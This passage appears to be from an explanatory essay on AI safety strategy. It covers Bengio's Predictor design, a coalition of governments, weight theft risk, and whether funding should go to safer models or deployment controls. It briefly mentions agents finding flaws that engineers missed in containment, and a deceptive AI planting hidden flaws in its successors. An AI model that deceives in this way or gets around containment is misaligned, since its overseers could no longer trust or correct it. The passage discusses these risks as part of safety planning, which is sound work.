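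Those laws should not exempt a system merely because its developer calls it non-agentic. A company could train a very capable Predictor under light rules and add the planner later without retraining. Regulators could prevent this by basing the rules on what the weights can do with a good planner and requiring a new assessment before anyone connects one.

A government can also be the operator. Bengio therefore wants a coalition of countries to agree to develop AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others, with verification so they do not have to trust each other. Wiblin objected that the members might together oppress everyone else, or that one member might eventually seize control. Bengio conceded there is no guarantee, but he thinks ten governments are harder to corrupt than one.

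Spending to prevent theft is most valuable before anyone takes the weights. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being stolen each year, and a thief would have an advantage only until equally good weights become freely available in three years. The chance of a theft within those three years is about 14%. Better security that reduced the annual chance to 1% would cut it to about 3%. According to UA.News, Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal.

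Securing the weights gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems before comparable weights spread. The remaining effort should go into leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data, because that is one of the few precautions that still works after the weights are stolen. Weight security and query limits don't help a developer that plans to publish its weights, so it has to decide before training which subjects to leave out.

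### Whether to start with the model or with deployment

The best argument for starting with the model is that the other defences depend on its predictions. A planner applies its constraints to predicted outcomes, a proof holds only if the world model is right, and the Guardrail uses the Predictor's estimates of harm. Containment also gets harder as models improve. OpenAI found this when its agents discovered flaws that its engineers had missed. Bengio adds that a deceptive AI used for AI research could plant hidden flaws in its successors, and people might never find them. Developers also can't easily fix the problem later, because LawZero's guarantees require training from scratch.

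The best argument for starting with deployment controls is that anyone who has the weights can give the model a goal, however well the developer trained it. These controls also work on the agents that companies already sell, whereas no one has built a full-scale Predictor. If Bengio is right that a small group using AI to seize power is a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, an honest Predictor without deployment controls could make the more likely catastrophe worse by giving that group reliable advice.

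Wiblin put a version of this choice to Bengio, saying that many safety researchers think the current course carries a 50% risk of disaster and that fixing the worst problems in existing systems could reduce it to 10%. By their reasoning, a fundamentally safer design could then remove at most another 10 points, a quarter as much. Bengio answered that the two efforts are not mutually exclusive and that the safer design would cost a fraction of what companies now spend.

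The fixes and the safer design can both deserve funding. Suppose the fixes reduce the risk from 50% to 10%, and the safer design has a 10% chance of working in time to remove the rest. The fixes then remove 40 percentage points of risk, and the safer design removes 1 on average. But if the fixes cost 50 times as much, they remove only 0.8 points for the same money. The fixes should get most of the budget because they remove far more risk in total, but nobody should cut the safer design to pay for a little more of them.

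The case for spending more on the model depends on experiments that LawZero has not finished. Bengio plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. He also plans to try the same training on larger existing models. If good results raised the chance of success from 10% to 50%, the safer design would be worth 5 points instead of 1 and would deserve a much larger share of the money. That spending still wouldn't stop a thief from copying the weights or an operator from adding a planner.
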